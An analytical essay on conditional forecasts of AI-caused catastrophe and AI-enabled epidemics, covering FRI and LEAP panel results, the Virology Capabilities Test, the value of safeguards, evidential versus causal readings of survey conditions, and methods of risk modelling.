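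Thorstad's estimate is about 250,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, and nearly all of the difference comes from two premises, alignment difficulty and disempowerment. If Thorstad accepted Carlsmith's 40% for both and changed nothing else, the total would rise from 0.00002% to 0.7%. Arguing with Thorstad about timelines would therefore do little to bring the two estimates closer.

Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrived at 2%. Wallace doubted that anyone could build APS systems by 2070 but thought they would be very dangerous if someone did. The engineer was nearly sure that someone could build them by then but expected people to prevent large failures. A survey that asked only for the total would have hidden this difference. If both became certain that APS systems were feasible and kept their other answers, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17% and the engineer's to only 2.5%.

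## Catastrophe forecasts that assume slow or rapid AI progress

Carlsmith's reviewers would have reacted very differently to learning that dangerous AI systems were feasible. In LEAP's ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, FRI asked a whole panel a similar hypothetical question. Panelists estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe if progress by 2030 is slow, with AI as a capable assistant, or rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical work.

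The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. The first two columns below come from FRI's summary of the wave, and the third comes from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Nothing assumed | Rapid divided by slow |
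|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 5 |

(All figures are expert medians.)

FRI describes this as a "roughly 5x increase" in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the risk by 2030 is more than twelve times as high. The difference grows from 0.9 percentage points by 2030 to 8 by 2100.

The ratio stays at five, which is odd. Assuming no catastrophe before 2050, someone whose answers matched the medians would put the risk for the following fifty years at about 1% in the slow world and 5% in the rapid one. If slow progress only delayed powerful AI by fifteen years or so, the two worlds should look much alike after 2050. In their written explanations, panelists argued that fast progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt, but this effect should matter most in the early decades. Some panelists may have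 taken slow progress until 2030 as a sign that AI will level off, and others may have picked a multiplier and applied it to every date.

The choice of experts can affect a forecast as much as the assumed pace of AI progress does. In the XPT, AI experts gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, without assuming any particular pace of progress. LEAP's experts, who include economists and policy specialists, gave 10% even when they assumed rapid progress.

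### Rebuilding the unconditional estimate

By the law of total probability, a person's unconditional estimate should be the average of their estimates for slow, moderate and rapid progress, weighted by how likely they think each scenario is. FRI's summary has no risk estimate for moderate progress, so suppose that it is 4.5% by 2100, a little over twice the figure for slow progress and a little under half the figure for rapid progress. For the weights, the nearest thing the panel has supplied is the vote shares that experts expected in 2025, which were 28% for slow, 49% for moderate and 23% for rapid. They aren't probabilities, but treating them as such gives:

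0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 4.5% + 0.23 × 10% = 5.1%

This is very close to the 5% that experts gave when no rate of progress was assumed. But the 4.5% is a guess, and other guesses would match the 5% less closely. The next table shows how the total for 2100 changes with that guess and with the weight on rapid progress. Slow and moderate progress share the remaining weight in the same proportion as before.

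| Chance of rapid progress | Total if moderate is as safe as slow (2%) | Total if moderate is in between (4.5%) | Total if moderate is as dangerous as rapid (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 3.9% | 7.2% |
| 14% | 3.1% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| 23% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 7.8% |
| 40% | 5.2% | 6.2% | 8.3% |
| 60% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 8.8% |

In the middle column, raising the probability of rapid progress by ten percentage points adds only about 0.6 points to the total. Someone who raised it from 5% to 60% would less than double their total estimate. The risk under moderate progress affects the total about as much, because that scenario is given so much of the probability.

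The figures for 2030 constrain the weights more tightly. Suppose a panelist gives the median answers, which are 1% under rapid progress, 0.08% under slow progress and 0.3% unconditionally, and considers moderate progress at least as dangerous as slow progress. If her probability of rapid progress is p, her unconditional estimate must be at least 1% × p + 0.08% × (1 − p), so p can be at most 24%. The same calculation gives a limit of 25% for 2050 and 38% for 2100.

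The 23% estimate from 2025 only just fits, but AI has advanced a lot since then. A panelist who now thinks rapid progress is 40% likely, and who accepts the two conditional estimates, should put the risk by 2030 at 0.45% or more.

All of this treats the panel's medians as one person's beliefs. As with Carlsmith's premises, medians don't combine exactly, and means don't either, even when everyone's answers are coherent:

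| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if progress isn't rapid | Risk if it is | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 10% | 1% | 10% | 1.9% |
| Nils | 20% | 2% | 5% | 2.6% |
| Oda | 60% | 2% | 40% | 24.8% |
| Median | 20% | 2% | 10% | 2.6% |
| Mean | 30% | 1.7% | 18.3% | 9.8% |

Combining the medians gives 3.6% instead of 2.6%, and combining the means gives 6.7% instead of 9.8%. The combined mean is too low because Oda both expects rapid progress and fears it most, and averaging the columns separately loses that connection. An analyst with access to the individual answers should combine each person's probabilities before taking a median or a mean.

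### How much of all catastrophic risk comes from AI

FRI also asked for the chance of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave 15% by 2100. FRI then divided each person's estimate for AI by their estimate for all causes. AI's median share of the total risk was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

Rough subtraction suggests that the experts see the risk of catastrophe from causes other than AI as nearly the same in every scenario. Under slow progress, if AI's 2% is 30% of the total, the total is about 6.7%, which leaves 4.7% for other causes. Under rapid progress, the total is 15% and AI accounts for 10%, which leaves 5%. With no assumption about the pace of progress, the experts' medians were 10% for all causes and 5% for AI, which also leaves 5%.

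The shares also depend on what counts as an AI catastrophe. FRI's summary uses both "AI-related" and "directly caused by AI", and a plague that terrorists designed with a chatbot's help might count only as "AI-related". According to FRI, people who gave AI a high share argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. People who gave it a low share treated the other routes as separate risks. The two groups may therefore have disagreed partly about which catastrophes to call AI catastrophes.

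With rapid progress, the total roughly doubled, from about 7% to 15%, so labels can't explain the whole effect. If panelists had only moved pandemics and wars from one category to the other, the total would have stayed the same.

### Conditional forecasts of cybercrime, democracy and smaller disasters

Panelists also forecast the cybercrime losses that Americans will report to the FBI. Reported losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, about twice the $10.3 billion reported in 2022.

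| Year | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | 24% |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | 43% |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 52% |

Even the forecast for rapid progress is modest. If losses kept growing as fast as they did from 2022 to 2025, they would exceed $80 billion in 2031. Experts who assumed rapid progress gave losses of $93 billion or more only a one-in-four chance.

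The difference for 2026 is surprising because more than five months of the year had passed when the survey closed. If losses up to then were the same in both scenarios, losses in the remaining months would have to be over 40% higher under rapid progress. Panelists already knew what AI could do in the spring of 2026, and the scenarios concerned what it would be able to do in 2030. They may have thought that rapid progress by 2030 would affect crime within months. It seems at least as likely that they gave different answers simply because they were given different scenarios.

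FRI asked experts how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit will class as authoritarian in 2040. It now classes two that way, China and Russia. Without any assumption about the pace of AI progress, the median expert expected the number to stay about the same. Assuming rapid progress, experts gave a roughly 25% chance of four or more and a 5% chance of five or more.

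The two results aren't comparable, so they don't show that AI has a large effect. A person whose median estimate is that the number will stay at two can still see a 25% chance of four or more, because up to half of the probability can lie above the median. To measure the effect, FRI would need to publish the chance of four or more with nothing assumed.

Another question asked when an AI-driven catastrophe would come, assuming that one happens. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the public gave 35%. Superforecasters gave 70%, so their low estimates of extinction risk don't come from a general belief that AI is harmless. Assuming that such an event does happen, experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and 50% by 2035. Multiplying the expert medians gives an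 unconditional chance of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

ESPAI could use this design in its fixed-probabilities format by first asking whether AI will ever reach a milestone, and then asking when, assuming it does. This would give people who doubt that AI will ever reach the milestone a sensible way to answer.

### Belief or contrast?

Respondents who see a slow scenario and a rapid one side by side can easily guess that the researchers expect two different estimates. They can also guess which should be higher, since few people would say that faster progress makes AI safer. They then only have to choose the size of the difference, and a round multiplier such as five is convenient. The gap between their estimates might therefore reflect the contrast the question invites more than their prior beliefs.

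FRI's summary does not make clear whether every panelist answered under both assumptions. But many panelists seem to have had both in mind, since the written explanations compare faster with slower progress.

The alternative is to show each person only one scenario, chosen at random. This keeps people from comparing scenarios, but someone who reads only the slow one may not think of it as slow, especially if it includes robots that unload dishwashers. People may also skim the assumption and report their usual estimate, which would make the gap between scenarios too small. Researchers also can't check whether a person's answers are consistent, because each person gives only one.

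It also takes more people, because differences between respondents no longer cancel out. If a typical answer is ten times higher or lower than the median, chance alone would typically make the geometric means of two groups of 100 experts differ by a factor of about 1.4. A five-fold effect would be easy to distinguish from chance, but a 1.5-fold effect would not.

FRI could get both kinds of evidence from one survey by asking everyone about both scenarios on separate screens, in random order, without announcing the second in advance. Each person would then give their first answer before seeing the other scenario. If the first answers were 3% for slow progress and 6% for rapid, while all the answers together gave 2% and 10%, most of the five-fold gap would come from seeing both scenarios.

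A further group could compare two scenarios that differ only in something almost irrelevant to catastrophe, such as whether AI can write a prize-winning novel. If their estimates of mass death still differed by a factor of two or three, that would be strong evidence that contrast inflates the gap. (Some people might reasonably take literary talent as a sign of other abilities, so the description would have to say that nothing else differs.)

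AI models could easily take the same test, because a model can answer each version in a fresh conversation without remembering the other. FRI already collects catastrophe forecasts from four leading models. In September 2026, their median forecast was 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, more than twice the experts' figures. When each model assumed that AI capabilities six months later would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimate for 2030 rose, and the group's estimate rose by a factor of 1.42. This assumption is much milder than LEAP's rapid scenario, so a smaller increase makes sense.

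It is unclear how far to trust such answers. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that models were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones when FRI tested them about a year earlier.

### Checking conditional answers against unconditional ones

Karger and colleagues' study of AI's economic effects provides better evidence about whether people's conditional answers make sense. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and its final sample included 69 economists. Each respondent gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, forecasts for each scenario, and forecasts that assumed no particular scenario. The survey took eight hours on average.

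On average, the economists gave slow progress a 38.6% probability, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Weighting their median forecast for each scenario by these probabilities gives a figure that can be compared with their unconditional forecasts.

| Economists' forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average | Nothing assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of US electricity, 2030 | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% | 4.2% | 4.0% |
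| AI's share of US electricity, 2050 | 5.0% | 8.3% | 15.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 12.6% | 10.1% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2050 | 25.0% | 44.7% | 62.0% | 39.5% | 40.0% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Workers' share of economic output, 2050 | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 50.1% | 50.0% |

The last two columns agree well. Where they differ most, the unconditional forecast is closer to the slow scenario, which isn't necessarily a mistake. Respondents gave their median, the value they thought the outcome was equally likely to exceed or fall short of. If rapid progress has only a 14% chance, it barely affects the median, however extreme its consequences would be. By contrast, each person's conditional probabilities of catastrophe must average exactly to their unconditional one.

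Karger and colleagues invited people whose conditional and unconditional forecasts conflicted to revise their answers, and for some of the checks they removed the forecasts of those who didn't. This explains some of the agreement between the two kinds of forecast, but they report that the whole process changed the group results only slightly.

A stricter test uses people's ranges as well as their middle values. Suppose Mia gives rapid progress a 30% chance and thinks that, if it happens, the share of adults working or looking for work is equally likely to end up above or below 50%. Then she must give at least a 15% chance to the share falling below 50%. If her unconditional forecast, which doesn't assume any particular pace of progress, gives only a 10% chance that the share falls below 58%, her answers conflict. Depending on the question, between 11% and 21% of the economists' fitted forecasts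 were incoherent because the unconditional range was too narrow for what they had said about rapid progress. Perhaps they hardly thought about rapid progress until a question described it.

The study also shows that people don't automatically give different answers to different scenarios. The superforecasters' median for average life satisfaction in the United States in 2050 was 7.0 out of 10 in all three scenarios. For unemployment in 2030, economists gave 5% under both slow and moderate progress. Contrast between scenarios is probably a bigger problem for catastrophe forecasts, because everyone can see which way the answer is supposed to go, but these results are evidence that it doesn't explain every gap.

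If contrast between the scenarios inflated the gap between forecasts, it would also inflate estimates calculated from that gap. Economists expected 59.2% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 under slow progress and 55.0% under rapid progress. From that 4.2-point gap, Karger and colleagues calculate that rapid AI progress would eliminate around 10 million jobs. Each point that came from contrast would add 2.7 million jobs to the estimated loss. Karger and colleagues also warn that the two scenarios would probably differ in more than AI, and Alexander explains that a conditional forecast doesn't by itself show causation.

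### Agreement about progress without agreement about risk

Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI will advance. The middle half of economists put the probability of rapid progress between 6.7% and 20%. In the rebuilt estimate for 2100, which assumes a 4.5% risk of catastrophe under moderate progress, that range would move the total risk only from 4.0% to 4.9%.

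In August 2025, METR, which evaluates the abilities of AI models, published a pilot survey with FRI that found the same pattern in forecasts of disaster. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. They measured progress by growth in "effective compute", which counts both bigger computers and better algorithms. If a new model performs as well as an old one would have with four times the computing power, effective compute has grown four-fold. Tripling meant that some two-year period would bring as much growth as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

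Without any assumption about AI progress, the median forecast of catastrophe was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. When participants assumed that AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. The gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because superforecasters raised their estimates. Assuming that AI beats humans on day-long research tasks gave participants much less new information, since many already expected that by 2027.

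Experts and superforecasters remained far apart on the consequences. They estimated the chance of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption in a single year. Experts' medians were above 18% for every event, and superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Assuming that progress triples, or even speeds up ten-fold, raised both groups' estimates by similar factors, so it did not bring them closer together. If both doubled, for example, 18% would become 36% and 0.5% would become 1%.

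With eight people, the median lies halfway between the fourth and fifth answers, so one person's change of mind can shift it a lot. METR therefore calls some of the group figures fragile, since participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. The gap between 18% and 0.5% is probably too big to be sampling error, but individual experts could have changed their answers a lot even though their median only moved from 20% to 20.5%.

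The groups may also have stayed apart because they read the same words but assumed different worlds. In their written explanations, experts generally took a tripling of progress to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split on that. A follow-up could first ask how likely AGI is if progress triples, and then ask about disasters on the assumption that progress has tripled and AGI exists. If the groups still disagreed by a factor of forty, differences over whether AGI had arrived couldn't be the reason. Several superforecasters might well keep their low numbers, because they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such disasters.

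## Epidemic risk forecasts that assume a capability or a safeguard

METR's forecasters may have pictured different worlds when they assumed that AI progress would triple. An assumption about a test result is less open to interpretation. In 2025, FRI asked experts how likely a human-caused epidemic would be if AI matched leading virologists on a test, and how much two safeguards would reduce the risk from very capable AI.

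### The panel and its forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes the answers of 22 superforecasters and 46 experts in biology or biosecurity, 27 of whom reported expertise in both fields. Everyone estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people.

They also gave estimates for 13 scenarios about what large language models (LLMs) can do. In one, an LLM matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about solving problems in laboratory work. In the scenarios, AI reaches these results in the first quarter of 2026.

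| Assumption | Chance of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing assumed | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, with both safeguards in place | 0.4% |

(All figures are expert medians. The superforecasters' answers to the capability scenarios were similar.)

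The abstract of the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, includes the 1.5% and the 0.4% but not the 1.25%. The safeguards reduce the risk by 0.85 percentage points, because the 0.4% belongs to the influenza scenario and should be compared with the 1.25%. A reader who sees only the abstract could easily compare it with the 1.5% instead and conclude that the reduction is 1.1 points.

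The safeguards are also easy to misread. The summary's key findings list measures against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety rules, and a legal requirement for companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Further down, the summary adds that the first safeguard also requires the most advanced models to be proprietary, so that nobody can download and modify them. A government that allowed those models to be released for download couldn't count on the full 0.85 points.

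### A test result that came years early

The median respondent expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. FRI and SecureBio, which helped create the test, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey.

According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, models began to beat individual virologists in February 2024. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8% on the test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. FRI's threshold was stricter than beating individual virologists, because a team should do better than its members working alone. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) describes a $37,000 grant in March 2025 to measure how a group of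 experts performs.

Suppose Petra, a biosecurity expert, gave the median answers of 0.3% and 1.5%. These are coherent only if she thought the test result had at most a 0.3 / 1.5 = 20% chance of arriving by early 2026, which fits with expecting it after 2030. When she hears about o3, she should raise her estimate to 1.5%, unless she has learned something else that matters. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, her expected number of deaths for 2028 would rise from 300 to 1,500.

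A later panel showed no sign of such a jump. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. FRI began planning the survey in August 2025, after the o3 result. The panel's median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage.

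The panels may simply have differed, or some people in the later one may not have heard about o3. The original experts may also have overestimated how much they would learn from a test result. They may have imagined that an AI with this score would give beginners a lot of practical help, and the later panel could see no obvious sign of such help.

A randomized trial supports this explanation. Active Site, a nonprofit, had 153 novices attempt laboratory work in mid-2025, some with LLMs and the internet and others with the internet alone. In the LLM group, 5.2% completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Before seeing the results, the median forecaster had predicted 27% for the LLM group and 12% for the internet-only group.

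When Parry and colleagues showed these results to 65 of the forecasters and surveyed them again, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. Knowing the answers to a virologist's questions is evidently different from being able to do a virologist's work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, likewise describes the VCT as a measure of knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

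The forecasters also estimated the risk under different results for a future trial with newer models. The median risk was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with LLMs succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. The last figure is very close to the original panel's 1.25% for a world in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The match is probably partly luck, because the tasks and the outcomes differed. But a trial with novices seems to be a better condition for such a forecast than a written test, because it measures more directly what people worry about.

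FRI could also survey the original 46 experts again. If those who forecast 1.5% if AI matches the top team now say 0.3%, their reasons for changing would be useful to know.

### What the safeguards are worth

FRI's biorisk questions are more useful for making decisions than forecasts that assume slow or rapid AI progress, because no single government can choose the pace of progress. The biorisk questions assume that a model has reached a stated test result, which anyone can check, or that safeguards are in place, which governments and companies can choose to adopt. The difference between the forecasts with and without the safeguards is an estimate of their benefit.

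In the influenza scenario, the safeguards lower the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. Since each epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, the safeguards prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year (0.0085 × 100,000). A government that would spend $10 million to prevent one death should be willing to pay $8.5 billion a year for them, and more if a typical epidemic would kill millions.

This holds only if AI gives half of non-experts that ability. If the government thinks there is a 10% chance of that, the scenario contributes 85 expected deaths and justifies spending $850 million a year. The safeguards might also do some good in the other 90% of cases, but estimating that benefit would require another pair of forecasts.

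The 0.4% forecast also assumes both safeguards are in place. A legislature that can require screening but has no power over foreign AI companies needs a forecast of the risk with screening alone. The drop from 1.25% to that forecast would be the benefit of screening, and the further drop to 0.4% would be the added benefit of the AI measures.

As with the slow and rapid scenarios, the contrast between the two conditions may have inflated the 0.85-point difference. A more basic problem is that people can read "if safeguards are adopted" in two ways, and subtracting one forecast from the other is valid for only one of them.

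### Adoption as news and adoption as an intervention

Under the evidential reading, an expert treats the safeguards as evidence and asks what the world is probably like if governments have adopted them. Under the causal reading, the expert imagines that someone puts the safeguards in place and asks what that would change. Ord used a causal condition when he imagined a button that rules out a great-power war.

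The evidential probability of an epidemic E given the adoption of safeguards S is P(E|S), and the causal one is P(E|do(S)). *Conditional prediction markets are evidential not causal* illustrates the difference with an imaginary law, the DRESS-WELL Act. Bettors think a boom in sales of Crocs shoes is twice as likely if the president passes the act. The president may pass it only if sales are already rising, so the bettors' estimate doesn't necessarily mean that the act would increase sales.

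Similarly, people who take heart medication have more heart attacks than people who don't, because doctors prescribe it to patients with bad hearts. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, dynomight warns that conditional bets have "all the same problems as observational studies" unless the people running the market are careful.

Suppose Petra thinks the next few years could be calm or alarming, for example because the police foil several attempted attacks. She believes that the safeguards would halve the risk in either case, but that governments will probably adopt them only if they are alarmed.

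| | Calm world | Alarming world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this world | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that governments adopt the safeguards | 10% | 90% |
| Risk of an epidemic without safeguards | 0.2% | 2% |
| Risk of an epidemic with safeguards | 0.1% | 1% |

Out of 1,000 possible futures, 800 are calm, and governments adopt the safeguards in 80 of them. The other 200 are alarming, and governments adopt the safeguards in 180. So if Petra learns that governments have adopted the safeguards, the world is alarming in 180 cases out of 260. Her estimate of the risk is then:

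(80 × 0.1% + 180 × 1%) / 260 = 0.72%

If she learns that they haven't, 720 of the remaining 740 futures are calm, and her estimate is:

(720 × 0.2% + 20 × 2%) / 740 = 0.25%

To find the effect of the safeguards, she should keep the chances of the two worlds at 80% and 20% and change only the safeguards. This gives 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.28% with them and 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.56% without them.

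| Reading | Risk with safeguards | Risk without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 0.72% | 0.25% |
| Causal | 0.28% | 0.56% |

Under the evidential reading, safeguards that halve the risk everywhere seem to nearly triple it. A government that subtracted one of Petra's evidential answers from the other would reject a policy that she thinks works very well.

The error can also make useless safeguards look effective. Suppose that governments are equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and that the risk is 0.2% under competent governments and 1% under incompetent ones, whether or not they adopt the safeguards. If 90% of competent governments and 10% of incompetent ones adopt them, the evidential risk is 0.28% with the safeguards and 0.92% without them. The safeguards therefore seem to remove more than two-thirds of the risk.

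FRI's experts first assumed that AI had given non-experts a dangerous ability, then considered the safeguards. That order was a good choice because the experts could no longer treat the adoption of safeguards as evidence about whether AI had the ability. They could still treat it as evidence of attempted attacks, but they estimated a much lower risk with safeguards, so that interpretation can't have dominated their answers.

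The bigger worry is that some of the 0.85 points may reflect government competence rather than the effect of the safeguards themselves. The screening requirement had to apply in the major economies, and if they all passed such laws, they would probably also cooperate on detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines. The experts may have taken that into account.

### Wordings that remove the ambiguity

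A survey can avoid the problem more easily than a betting market can, because it can tell people what to assume about why a policy was adopted. Bets pay out according to what happens, so bettors have to consider the possible reasons themselves. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* objects for this reason to using bets on Tesla's share price to decide whether to fire Elon Musk. If the directors would fire Musk only after discovering something terrible, the bets would partly reflect that discovery rather than the effect of firing him.

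Here are three ways to ask about the same safeguards:

- "Suppose you learn on January 1, 2028, that governments have adopted the safeguards. What is the chance of an epidemic that year?" This wording makes the evidential reading explicit.
- "Suppose the safeguards take effect on January 1, 2028, under a law that would have taken effect whatever happened before then. What is the chance of an epidemic that year?" This is mostly causal, but people might still wonder what kind of government passes such a law.
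- "Suppose a lottery decides whether the safeguards take effect on January 1, 2028. What is the chance of an epidemic that year if the draw is yes? What if it is no?" This is the clearest causal wording, because the result of a lottery reveals nothing about the danger or the government.

Adding "everything else being equal" to a question about safeguards is risky because safeguards are supposed to change other things, such as how many people attempt an attack. If respondents hold those fixed too, their estimate of the benefit will be too low. It would be better to specify that the world is the same up to the day the safeguards take effect.

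The evidential reading is right for the test result, though, because a high score on the VCT matters only for what it shows about the model and doesn't itself cause an epidemic. A good questionnaire would therefore begin, "Suppose you learn that a model has matched the top team", and then use the lottery to ask about the safeguards.

A split ballot could show how much this matters. Half of the experts would get the "if safeguards are in place" version of the question, and the other half would get the lottery version. If the lottery version reduced the estimated benefit from 0.85 points to 0.5, a government should use the lower figure.

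Experiments with simulated experts show that small clarifications can prevent errors on conditional questions. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) had panels of LLMs estimate the risks of cyberattacks. One question asked for the size of the payment if a victim pays. The background information listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. Four of the five panelists in each panel started from the product, $165,000, which is the average over all victims. When the question stated the conditional amount explicitly, the error disappeared. Human experts might read more carefully, but they are unlikely to be immune to the same confusion.

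### Estimating each step of a risk model

Researchers can also estimate the benefit of a safeguard without asking anyone to imagine its adoption. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at the research organization SaferAI divide a risk into steps and have experts estimate how AI changes each one. They have so far tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks.

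The method has six stages. Analysts choose a scenario, such as a particular kind of criminal group attacking a particular kind of company. They break the scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack. Next they estimate these numbers for a world without AI, largely from historical data. For each number that AI might change, they choose a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), and experts estimate what the number would be at about five levels of AI performance on that benchmark. Finally, a computer combines the estimates.

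The experts see a task from the benchmark and assume that it is the hardest one an AI can solve. Murray and colleagues define this as solving the task more than nine times out of ten and mostly failing at anything harder. The experts then estimate, for instance, how likely a criminal group with full access to this AI is to develop a certain kind of malware. The instructions explicitly encourage them to treat the assumed capability as evidence of what else the AI could do.

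Suppose criminals make 40 attempts a year, each attack takes three steps, and a successful attack does $5 million of damage.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Successful attacks per year | Damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.8 | $4 million |
| AI that solves the task | 50% | 40% | 30% | 2.4 | $12 million |
| The same AI with a safeguard | 50% | 40% | 15% | 1.2 | $6 million |

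The safeguard saves $6 million a year. This is a causal estimate because the analyst changes only the number that the safeguard affects. The table also shows that a safeguard that made step 1 harder without affecting step 3 could save just as much, even though AI doesn't help with step 1.

The weakness is that the other numbers might change too. If AI triples an attacker's chance of success, more people will probably try. With 80 attempts instead of 40, the damage from the AI would be $24 million instead of $12 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet model this connection between the chance of success and the number of attackers. Their estimate also excludes harm by any route they didn't model, so, like Carlsmith's chain, it can easily be too low.

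On the other hand, they avoid the mistake of multiplying medians. Each run of the simulation picks one expert and uses that person's estimates for every step.

There is little evidence that experts can supply good numbers for each step. To test their review process, Murray and colleagues sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and the expert objected to all three. One person noticing large errors doesn't show that the other nine numbers were accurate. A single model can also take experts up to a month of part-time work.

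Active Site's trial is a harder test because it measured an input to a biological risk model, the share of novices who succeed with an LLM's help. The median forecaster predicted 27%, about five times the actual 5.2%. In a model that multiplies the probabilities of each step, that error would have made the estimated risk from novices about five times too high. Yet when the forecasters learned the true figure, their direct estimate of the epidemic risk fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. They may have thought that most of the risk came from laboratory accidents or trained scientists, or they may not have thought through what the trial implied. Building a risk model would have required them to state where they thought the risk came from.

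## Finding the events that would change a risk estimate

The result of Active Site's trial surprised forecasters but barely changed their estimates of epidemic risk. In two projects published in 2024, FRI asked people which developments in the next few years would most change their estimates of the long-run risk from AI, and by how much.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the first project, which ran in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project,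 recommended or approved them.

The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated online. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarize that person's views. Everyone estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

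| | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so as a group they hardly changed. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of those six credited the reaction of governments and the public to AI risk that spring, just after the release of GPT-4, rather than the skeptics' arguments. By the end, each side could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably didn't cause their disagreement.

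### How to score an event

Suppose Selma puts the chance of an AI catastrophe (U) at 5%. She thinks that some event C has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it does, she would put the risk at 15%, and if it doesn't, at 2.5%. Her answers are coherent, because the two conditional estimates average to the unconditional one:

0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 3% + 2% = 5%

Learning that C happened would triple her estimate from 5% to 15%, and learning that it didn't would halve it to 2.5%. The rise is four times as large as the fall but a quarter as likely, so the two cancel out. This is true of any event and anyone whose probabilities are coherent, so such a person can't expect their estimate to be higher, on average, in 2030 than it is today.

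FRI scores an event by how much uncertainty about U its outcome would remove on average. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is zero when a probability is 0% or 100% and highest at 50%:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The score is the expected fall in entropy as a share of the starting entropy:

score = [H(P(U)) − P(C) × H(P(U|C)) − P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))] / H(P(U))

For Selma and C, the score is 10.3%. An event that revealed for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would score 100%. FRI calls the expected fall in entropy "value of information", but it measures only how far beliefs move, not whether anyone would act differently.

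People with low risk estimates can't coherently expect an event to raise them by a large proportion. For example, a skeptic at 0.1% can't coherently give more than a 10% chance to any event that would raise the estimate to 1%.

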